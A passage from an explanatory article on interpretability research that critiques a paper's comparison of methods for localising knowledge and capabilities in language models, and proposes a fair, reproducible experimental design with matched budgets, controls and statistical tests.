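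Naganna and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each neuron's score over 100 prompts in each format before comparing formats. They found a shared core of arithmetic neurons. This is consistent with the low overlap between arithmetic and programming, because their Python prompts asked the model to evaluate a calculation written in code, not to write a program.

### The final table

Huang and colleagues collect the results in one table, with their own method in the last row. Impact is the score after intervening on the located part minus the best score from several random selections.

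| Method | Overlap | Share of the model | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 37.3 | 0.2 | 11.4 |
| Causal tracing and ROME | 32.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge circuits | 7.2 | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Capability neurons | 96.4 | 0.2 | 20.0 |

According to the slides, the impact scores for the first three methods come from each method's own validation test. The 11.4 for knowledge neurons is close to their 12.8-point lead over random neurons when activations are doubled. Zeroing activations would have given about −10. The 0.0 comes from comparing ROME edits at different layers. If the 10.5 for circuits comes from the recall test, the best random circuits recalled about 1.8 per cent of facts. The located circuits would then have recalled nearly seven times as many, which gives little reason to think they are unrelated to the facts.

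The paper doesn't give a source for the 20.0 it lists for capability neurons. Only one difference among its main fine-tuning and erasure results matches. After ten passes through the Emotion dataset, GPT-J scored 48.58 when trained on the located neurons and 28.54 when trained on random ones, a difference of 20.04. If this is the source, the last row combines an overlap for maths in Llama 2 7B with a training result for emotions in GPT-J. Either way, a gain from fine-tuning and the share of facts whose probability went up are different quantities, so ranking the methods by impact is meaningless.

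The reported sizes have problems too. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. The first method's 15.3 neurons are 0.003 per cent of these, not 0.2 per cent, and three of 28 layers are 10.7 per cent, not 16.7 per cent. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the figure for capability neurons is a share of the MLP neurons, while the figure for circuits is a share of all the model's weights.

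The paper's limitations section also says that the experiments used only GPT-2, and not models such as Llama 2, but its tables report results for two sizes of Llama 2. These inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the exact figures, though they don't settle whether capabilities can be localised.

### Why averaging raises agreement

Huang and colleagues obtained the 96.4 per cent in the overlap column by comparing neurons selected from different problems, not from reworded prompts. They split 1,600 GSM8K problems into two subsets and selected neurons by their average score within each subset. If the subsets were equal in size, each selection was based on 800 problems, whereas the other three methods used one prompt per selection. The choice of model matters much less than the number of prompts, since the same split gave 95.7 per cent in GPT-J.

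An invented example shows how much averaging can affect which neurons are selected. A model has 1,000 neurons. For some dataset, 100 of them have a true average score of 1 and the other 900 have a true average of 0. On a single input, each score varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The method selects every neuron that scores above 0.5.

With bell-shaped variation, an important neuron passes this cutoff on 84.1 per cent of inputs and an unimportant one on 15.9 per cent. The method therefore selects about 84 important and 143 unimportant neurons, or 227 in all. A second input gives a selection of the same size, and the expected number of neurons in both is

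100 × 0.841² + 900 × 0.159² ≈ 93

so the overlap is 93 / 227, or 41 per cent. Averaging over n inputs divides the standard deviation by √n:

| Inputs averaged | Important neurons selected | Other neurons selected | Neurons in both selections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 143 | 93 | 41% |
| 4 | 98 | 20 | 96 | 81% |
| 16 | 100 | 0.03 | 100 | 100% |

Every row uses the same model and method, yet the overlap rises from 41 to almost 100 per cent with only 16 inputs. Real neurons don't fall into two neat groups, so agreement should rise more slowly for them. The paper's appendix shows that agreement between subsets also increases with more data in real models.

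Averaging would make almost any score repeatable, including raw activation, which Dai and colleagues found to be a poor guide to a neuron's effect. The 96.4 per cent overlap is therefore evidence that the sample was large enough to measure the average scores precisely, not that the neurons carry a capability. On a single prompt with a one-token answer, capability neurons and knowledge neurons are also scored in almost the same way, so the overlap in capability neurons between two wordings would probably be much closer to 37 per cent than to 96.

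Selections based on a single run can differ even when the prompt stays the same. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used gradients to rank neurons in several cases where a model got stuck repeating itself. Between runs of the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by an average of 9.7 per cent in one model and 20.5 per cent in a larger one. The generated text also differed between runs, so these figures don't measure noise alone. Still, they suggest that low overlap between the neurons selected for two wordings of a fact is weak evidence that the model stores the fact in two places.

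### Correcting for chance

The overlap column also mixes units of very different sizes. Two random sets of three layers from GPT-J's 28 share 3/28 of their layers on average, or 10.7 per cent. With the correction introduced earlier, the result for causal tracing becomes

(0.327 − 0.107) / (1 − 0.107) = 0.246

or about 25 per cent. Two random sets of 15 neurons from 458,752 almost never share any, so the figure for knowledge neurons stays at 37.3 per cent. The 96.4 per cent hardly changes either, because the selection contains only 0.14 per cent of the MLP neurons.

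For circuits, the correction for chance depends on what the 7.2 per cent measures. If it is the share of weights that two circuits have in common, and each circuit contains 1.6 per cent of the weights, the corrected overlap is about 5.7 per cent. If it is the share of pairs that are identical, chance accounts for almost none of it.

The 25 per cent for causal tracing could still be too high, because tracing tends to find the same region of the model for many facts. If it always picked three layers out of the same ten, two unrelated facts would overlap by 30 per cent and the corrected figure would be 4 per cent. The figure could also be too low, because the test counts near misses as complete misses. Layers 5, 6 and 7 have no overlap with layers 8, 9 and 10, even though neighbouring layers often have similar tracing scores. Reporting the overlap between different facts and the average distance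 between the selected layers would help with both problems.

### Agreement between datasets

If a set of neurons carries a capability, the same neurons should reappear for other datasets that need that capability. Huang and colleagues published this comparison for Llama 2 7B, and it supports their case better than the split of GSM8K does. All figures are percentages.

| Neurons located with | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDb | Code25K |
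|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96 | 92 | 40 | 42 | 15 |
| Emotion | 40 | 41 | 98 | 43 | 13 |
| Code25K | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 90 |

The two maths datasets, GSM8K and MetaMath, overlap by 92 per cent, far more than either overlaps with anything else. But MetaMath consists partly of reworded GSM8K problems, so this is close to comparing a dataset with itself. Emotion and IMDb, the other related pair, both test whether the model can judge the feeling in a text, yet they overlap by only 43 per cent, hardly more than IMDb overlaps with school maths.

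The shared neurons may also function differently on the two datasets. Cavus and colleagues cite safety neurons as an example, which overlap significantly with helpfulness neurons but have different activation patterns.

Code25K is clearly different from the other four datasets, although its overlap of 13 to 15 per cent is still many times the level expected by chance. This may be because it involves programming, or because its answers are long stretches of code rather than short labels or options. A second programming dataset would have helped separate these explanations.

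Five datasets are also too few for a convincing statistical test. There are only 15 ways to divide them into two pairs and one left over, so even if the real grouping had the largest gap between related and unrelated datasets, a random grouping would match it one time in 15 (6.7 per cent). *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 46 tasks and six models for a similar comparison. It selects the top 0.1 per cent of the neurons that support the correct answer for each task. To test whether tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains, it reassigns the tasks' domain labels at random 10,000 times.

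### Which conclusions survive

The finding that locations identified with a single prompt depend on its wording holds up well, since Chen and colleagues independently found the same in three other models. Facts may still have a location, because Chen and colleagues got better results by combining each neuron's scores over several wordings. Huang and colleagues applied the same remedy to datasets, and it seems to help with facts too.

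Their warning about validation tests also survives, at least for editing, where the results of Hase and colleagues support it.

Studying capabilities makes practical sense because each one comes with hundreds of examples. Researchers can average out the noise, keep some examples for testing, and try the selection on another dataset. With a single fact, they soon run out of natural ways to reword it. There is also independent evidence that some capabilities depend heavily on a few components, such as the maths heads that Bair and colleagues found.

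The paper's title makes the stronger claim that capabilities can be localised "rather than individual knowledge". This remains unproven because capabilities and individual knowledge were not tested in the same way. A fairer comparison would average the scores for one fact over many wordings, split the wordings into two halves, and check whether the halves agree as well as two equally small samples of GSM8K problems do.

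No published reply or direct replication seems to exist as of October 2026. Later papers cite the result without rerunning the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, mention the capability neurons as background to their experiments on attention heads. Huang and colleagues have released their code, which should make the missing comparison easier to run.

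## How to design a fair and reproducible comparison

Huang and colleagues changed the data, the test and how they counted size from one method to the next, so their table can't show which method works best. A fair comparison would change only the method. This is difficult because a neuron search and a circuit search produce different kinds of selections, and the experimenter has to decide, before seeing any results, how to measure both on the same scale.

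### Stating the claim in advance

The claim "arithmetic is located in these neurons" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the model, the prompts that define arithmetic, the kind of location (readable, causal or editable), the units, the budget and how it is counted, and the intervention. An example is "Holding these 427 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B at their average activations lowers accuracy on new arithmetic problems by at least 20 points more than doing the same to random neurons from the same layers, and lowers accuracy on unrelated tasks by at most 2 points."

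*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) shows the value of deciding early what a claim covers. The researchers wanted to restore a behaviour that a model suppresses on unfamiliar inputs. They registered their criteria in advance, used a pilot to pick one of five candidate sites, then ran a separate confirmatory test. Transplanting activations at that site restored the behaviour more often than the controls did. But the automatic system they built to apply the finding never switched on in 2,400 test generations. This failure didn't contradict the registered claim, which covered only the location.

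*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) provides a checklist for auditing claims about minimal circuits, written as a prompt for a language model. The checklist requires evidence of sufficiency, necessity and sparsity, a test on held-out data, causal interventions, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds or ways of breaking ties. In a demonstration, a toy explanation of the circuit for identifying indirect objects met most of the criteria but failed the checks on seeds and tie-breaking.

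The checklist suits a single circuit, and its creators don't claim that it is exhaustive. For comparing methods, it omits damage to other tasks, how size is counted, the computation and tuning each method received, and the correction for running many tests. A circuit containing one of the universal heads could satisfy every item.

### Fixing the prompts and splitting the data

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of model. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) studied why code models tend to write Python when nobody specifies a language. They took the probability a model gave to the opening keywords of another language and subtracted the probability it gave to Python's. They then compared this difference between matched prompts in the two languages, where the largest possible gap is 2.

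The gap was about 1.6 on prompts built so that the next token had to reveal the language. The same models had a gap of about 0.01 on ordinary code from a public dataset, because those prompts ended at points where a keyword that revealed the language was unlikely to come next. No search could find a circuit for the preference on the ordinary code, since there was almost no preference to remove.

An experimenter should choose at least two sets of prompts for the capability and check that the intact model performs well on both before trying to locate it. They should also hold the exact model version, prompt template, scoring software and number format fixed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* keeps its 16-bit and 32-bit experiments separate because they used different configurations.

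The data then needs to be split into a discovery set for the search, a tuning set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final measurement. Nguyen and colleagues used 2,000 arithmetic problems for discovery and 1,000 others for testing. They fixed their selection of heads before the test and ran the intact model under the same conditions.

Bair and colleagues used the same 100 GSM8K problems to find heads and choose settings, then reported results on the full dataset. Reusing problems can inflate a result, but the possible effect here is small. Even if all 100 were among the 1,319 test problems and the model failed every one after the heads were removed, they would account for about 6 points of the 40.6-point drop. Accuracy on the other problems would still have fallen by about 37 points.

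### Equal data, tuning and computation

Every method should use the same discovery prompts, including any prompts for unrelated tasks. Bair and colleagues could filter out universal heads only because they had searched on several tasks. Comparing filtered heads with unfiltered neurons would give the heads an unfair advantage in specificity. A simple remedy is to rank every unit, whatever its type, by its score on arithmetic minus its score on the control prompts.

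The comparison also needs to apply the same rule to every method for components that push against the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the circuit-model distance, a standard benchmark score, penalises methods for correctly finding such components. In a removal test, ranking components by signed effect keeps these components out of the selection.

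Searches that make equal selections don't necessarily use equal computation, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* notes about its own comparison of head searches. The fairest rule is probably to cap the combined computation for searching and tuning. With a cap of 1 million passes, a method that takes 10,000 passes per search can try 100 settings, while one that takes 300,000 can try three. This favours fast methods, but speed is a real advantage. Scoring the chosen setting on a separate test set prevents the best of 100 noisy results from looking better than it is.

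Methods that combine the scores of several others, such as the ensembles in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), should pay for all of them.

### Matching the size of selections

Suppose a head method selects five heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a head makes its query and output matrices unused. Each matrix has 524,288 weights, so the five heads account for about 5.2 million weights. An MLP neuron has 12,288 weights, so a neuron method with the same weight budget can select about 427 neurons. One MLP layer has about 176 million weights, as many as 168 heads, so this budget is too small for a method that selects whole layers.

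This count leaves out the key and value weights, which each head shares with three others. If an experimenter removes one head, the other three still use them. Adding a quarter of the shared weights to each head, as in the table of sizes at the start, raises the total for five heads to 6.6 million, or 533 neurons. Counting the shared weights in full raises it to 10.5 million, or 853 neurons, if the heads are in five different groups.

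For removal, the lowest count is appropriate unless all four heads in a group are selected, because removing them all also leaves their shared weights unused. For fine-tuning, the full count is better if the shared weights are trainable, because training them changes all four heads. Heads from the same group are sometimes selected together. Bair and colleagues found this for maths in Qwen 2.5 3B, among other cases, and suggest that such heads may rely on the same keys and values.

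Matching by weights is only one option. These invented results show how the choice can change the winner:

| Selection | Weights | Points lost on arithmetic | Points lost on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 5.2 million | 40 | 1 |
| 5 neurons | 0.06 million | 2 | 0 |
| 150 neurons | 1.8 million | 25 | 1 |
| 427 neurons | 5.2 million | 48 | 5 |

Heads win by 40 points to 2 when the numbers of units are equal, but neurons win by 48 to 40 when the numbers of weights are equal. Heads win again, by 40 to 25, when the damage to general performance is equal. The number of units matters most to someone who wants to study each one by hand, the number of weights to someone who wants to fine-tune them, and damage to general performance to someone who wants to remove a capability.

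Matching by damage also needs a large control set. If removing a selection turns 5 per cent of control answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points on 1,000 questions. That is too imprecise to match selections at a loss of 1 point. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points.

A comparison can be unfair if it counts units of different sizes as equal. Kumar and colleagues count a head and a whole MLP block as one component each, although in CodeLlama-7B a block has about 65 times as many weights as a head. Their circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, but 97 per cent of that model's components are heads. They compared each circuit with random sets of the same size. If they matched only the number of components, the random sets would usually have had far fewer weights, which could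 explain part of the circuits' advantage.

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) includes a better check. The researchers trained small added matrices, called adapters, in different layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Adapters covering all the layers had more capacity than those covering a few, so the researchers also enlarged the local adapters or shrank the full set until their capacities roughly matched. The main differences between layers largely remained.

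### Sweeping the budget

Even with a good counting rule, a comparison needs more than one budget. Kumar and colleagues ran their search on 15 combinations of base model and programming language. It found a circuit that beat random sets for one combination when it could keep 12 components, and for six when it could keep 40. Only CodeLlama-7B with Rust passed at both budgets, so a study with a single budget could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

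A sweep also shows where adding more units stops increasing the effect. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) removed growing numbers of heads from two models that process images and text, and chose 30 heads for one and 25 for the other because the damage levelled off there. Experimenters who choose a budget this way should use the tuning set. Otherwise, they would be scoring each method at the budget where it happens to do best on the test.

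### One intervention for every method

Experimenters remove a neuron or head by overwriting its activation, but a weight method may select only some of the weights in a neuron or head. They can extend mean ablation to single weights. If a weight w multiplies an input x, they set the weight to zero and add the constant w × x̄ to the result, where x̄ is the average input. For example, with w = 2 and x̄ = 3, the contribution is always 6, even on a prompt where x is 5 and the weight would normally contribute 10.

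Applying this to all of a neuron's output weights holds the neuron at its average activation, and applying it to a head's output matrix holds the head at its average output. One piece of code can therefore remove any selection of neurons, heads or weights. For circuits, the experimenter can remove every component that has at least one selected connection, and run an additional test that cuts only the selected connections.

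The averages should come from varied text, including the control tasks, so that the ablation also removes signals common to all sums. Every method that ablates components during its search should use the same replacement, so that the final test favours none of them. Repeating the final test with zero ablation would show whether the ranking depends on the replacement.

Sufficiency is harder to compare across families. Keeping five heads and ablating the other heads usually leaves all the MLP blocks working, while keeping 427 neurons usually leaves all the heads working. Ablating everything outside the selection would be consistent, but five heads with no MLP blocks would almost certainly fail. Reporting sufficiency within each family seems better than ranking the families by it.

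### Control selections

Random sets used for comparison should match the located set in size, type of unit and layer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* drew 120 such sets per seed in its main experiment. In another experiment, it selected eight heads using prompts made of symbols, then removed those heads during a task about written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 when random heads from the same layers were removed, so the drop depended on the specific heads and not just their layers.

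Random sets rarely contain keystone neurons or universal heads. The experimenter should therefore also run each method on an unrelated task, such as verb agreement, remove the components it finds, and measure arithmetic again.

The most active units make a useful third control because finding them takes almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues describe ranking by size as training-free, although ranking activations still requires data. A gradient method has to beat this ranking to justify its extra passes.

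Testing every unit separately gives a reference for checking the fast methods. On prompts of ten tokens, a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second could test all 1,024 heads on 1,000 prompts in about 26 minutes, and all 458,752 neurons on 100 prompts in about 19 hours. Testing every set of units is infeasible, since there are about 9 trillion ways to choose five heads. The reference therefore misses heads that matter only in combination.

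A search that ought to find nothing is also a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes applying the method to models with randomised weights, or to the original model with shuffled labels. For arithmetic, an experimenter could shuffle the answers among the prompts, so that "226 – 68 =" is paired with 38. If disabling what this search selects damages arithmetic as much as disabling what the real search selects, the method may be finding whatever produces numbers.

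### A model with a planted skill

An experimenter can use the injection benchmark's approach, training only a chosen set of weights, to teach Llama an invented operation such as a ◊ b = 2a + b. The original model hasn't learned the operation, so resetting those weights to their original values removes it.

Planting the skill only in neurons would favour neuron methods, since a head method couldn't find those neurons. A fair test needs separate versions with the skill planted in neurons, in heads and in scattered weights. Each method will probably do best on its own kind of unit, so how badly it does on the others is more interesting.

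### Seeds, errors and repeated tests

If a model's true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n problems has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points on 100 problems and 1.4 points on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. A 4-point difference between two methods could easily be noise on the smaller set.

Comparing methods on the same problems reduces the noise. Suppose accuracy is 40 per cent after removing method A's selection and 44 per cent after removing method B's. If the two results came from separate samples of 1,319 problems each, the difference would have a standard error of 1.9 points. If they came from the same 1,319 problems, and only the first damaged model was correct on 4 per cent of them and only the second on 8 per cent, the standard error would be 0.9 points, making the 4-point difference much more convincing.

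A paired bootstrap applies the same idea without a formula. It draws 1,319 problems at random, with repeats, and calculates the difference between the methods on that sample. After this is repeated 10,000 times, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the confidence interval. If many prompts come from one template, the bootstrap should draw templates rather than individual prompts. Kumar and colleagues' 64 main prompt pairs come from only four templates, so a test that treats them as independent may understate the uncertainty.

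The search adds its own variation, which can be much larger. Bair and colleagues report a 40.6-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three seeds. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the average drop is therefore about 17 points either way. With ten seeds and the same standard deviation, it would be about 5 points either way. Running more seeds would help far more here than adding test problems. Méloux and colleagues warn that relying on a single unstable estimate could create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

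Each seed should draw a new discovery set, because a new seed is useful only if it changes something. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, three of the four kinds of prompt were fixed sequences, so the search returned the same heads for all five seeds. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't test stability over new prompts.

To compare a selection with random sets, an experimenter can calculate

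p-value = (1 + number of random sets that did at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets)

With 30 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or 0.032, which is low enough for one test but not for 15. If only one of 15 selections were better than random, detecting it after correcting for multiple tests would take at least 299 random sets. The tests should also be two-sided, because Nguyen and colleagues found that removing heads sometimes improves a model.

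Correcting for multiple tests matters because testing all 458,752 neurons at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 23,000 false positives even if no neuron mattered. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, suggests that statisticians could develop multiple-testing methods for this kind of screening.

Two common corrections are Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests, m. Benjamini–Hochberg, which Kumar and colleagues used, is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the positive results. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, then counts every result up to the last one that passes as significant. For p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three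 results are significant, whereas only the first is significant under Bonferroni.

Planning fewer tests also helps. Four methods allow six pairwise comparisons. Repeating these at five budgets on three test sets makes 90 tests, of which four or five would look significant by chance. Naming one main budget and one main test set in advance reduces the number to six. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* similarly tested a set of planned contrasts instead of every pair.

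### An example design for arithmetic

The causal claim here is that some set of about 5.2 million weights in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is necessary for arithmetic and much less important for other tasks. For each of ten seeds, the experimenter draws 300 sums with one-token answers and 200 control prompts about capital cities and verb agreement. Every method searches on these 500 prompts and uses another 200 for tuning.

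| | Neuron method | Head method | Circuit method | Weight method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Integrated gradients, averaged over prompts | Removing each head, then a greedy search among the best 100 | EAP-IG on a graph of heads and neurons | Learned mask over blocks of 64 × 64 weights |
| Selection at the main budget | 427 neurons | 5 heads | For example, 3 heads and 171 neurons | 1,280 blocks |
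| Passes for one search | 640,000 | 757,000 | 11,000 | 300,000 |

Each method may use up to 1 million passes per seed, including tuning. That takes about 25 minutes on the GPU described earlier, so 40 searches would take about 17 hours. The mask figure assumes 2,000 training steps of 50 prompts each and counts each backward pass as two passes because it computes gradients for weights.

The head method needs no compressed sensing because the prompts are short enough to test every head. The circuit method adds connections in order of score until the heads and neurons they join reach the weight budget. It uses individual neurons because whole MLP blocks would exceed that budget.

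The choice of weight method is the least settled. A mask over individual weights would need 7 billion trainable numbers. A mask over blocks of weights would need only 1.7 million, but the blocks are arbitrary and might make weight methods look worse than they are. Weight patching would be a good alternative if the question were what instruction tuning added to the model. Sun and colleagues mainly scored components using an internal direction for each instruction. Scoring them by the change in the model's output gave very similar top heads and neurons on one task in Llama 3.1 8B, so weight patching may also suit skills that have no clear internal direction.

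The sweep uses these budgets:

| Weights (millions) | Heads | Neurons | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 85 | 256 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 171 | 512 |
| 5.2 (main budget) | 5 | 427 | 1,280 |
| 10.5 | 10 | 853 | 2,560 |
| 21.0 | 20 | 1,707 | 5,120 |

The test sets are 1,000 new short sums, the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and control tasks not used in the search. GSM8K is the main test because a selection that affects only short sums may be specific to their format. The 299 random sets for each method need to be tested only on the short sums, which takes 299,000 passes per method.

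The experimenter reports the results in one table, with a 95 per cent interval for every estimate. To make the overlaps comparable, the experimenter counts shared weights rather than shared units and corrects for chance overlap using random selections from the same layers.

| Selection | Necessity, new sums | Necessity, GSM8K | Specificity | Corrected overlap between seeds | Planted weights found | Passes |
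|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron method | | | | | | |
| Head method | | | | | | |
| Circuit method | | | | | | |
| Weight method | | | | | | |
| Random, same layers | | | | | | |
| Found for an unrelated task | | | | | | |
| Most active units | | | | | | |

Different patterns in this table would favour different methods:

- Neurons would come out ahead if removing 427 of them harmed both arithmetic tests more than removing five heads did, with no more damage to the control tasks.
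- Heads would come out ahead if one or two were enough to disable arithmetic while neuron selections needed a much larger budget. This would suggest that arithmetic depends on a bottleneck in moving numbers between positions.
- The circuit method would come out ahead if its mixture of heads and neurons beat both pure selections. Its case would be stronger if cutting only the selected connections did nearly as much damage to arithmetic and less to other tasks.
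- The weight method would come out ahead if removing blocks harmed arithmetic as much as removing the whole heads and neurons they belong to, while sparing more of the model's other abilities.

If selecting the most active units worked as well as all four methods, the experiment would give no reason to use any of them. If two methods tied on necessity and specificity, we could choose between them by comparing their overlap between seeds and the computation they require. A method with a high necessity score but little overlap may still be useful for disabling arithmetic, but its list of units would be a poor basis for an explanation.

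### What to release

Researchers can check a comparison only if they can repeat the parts they doubt. Kumar and colleagues released their code, configurations, prompts and results for all 55 of their runs. An earlier version of their study covered only base models, with a budget of 12 components and one set of prompts, and concluded that the preference for Python had no small, steerable location. Readers can use the full set of runs to see which of those choices the conclusion depended on.

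For the arithmetic design, a complete release would include:

- the code, with software versions, number format and exact model version
- the selected units for every seed and budget, with their scores and the rule for breaking ties
- all prompts, with the set each one belonged to, and the text used to calculate averages
- the random seeds for the searches, the data splits and the control selections
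- the answer to every test problem under every intervention, so that others can run paired tests
- every setting tried, including the ones that failed, and the computation each one used
- the claim and planned tests as written before the experiment, with any later changes
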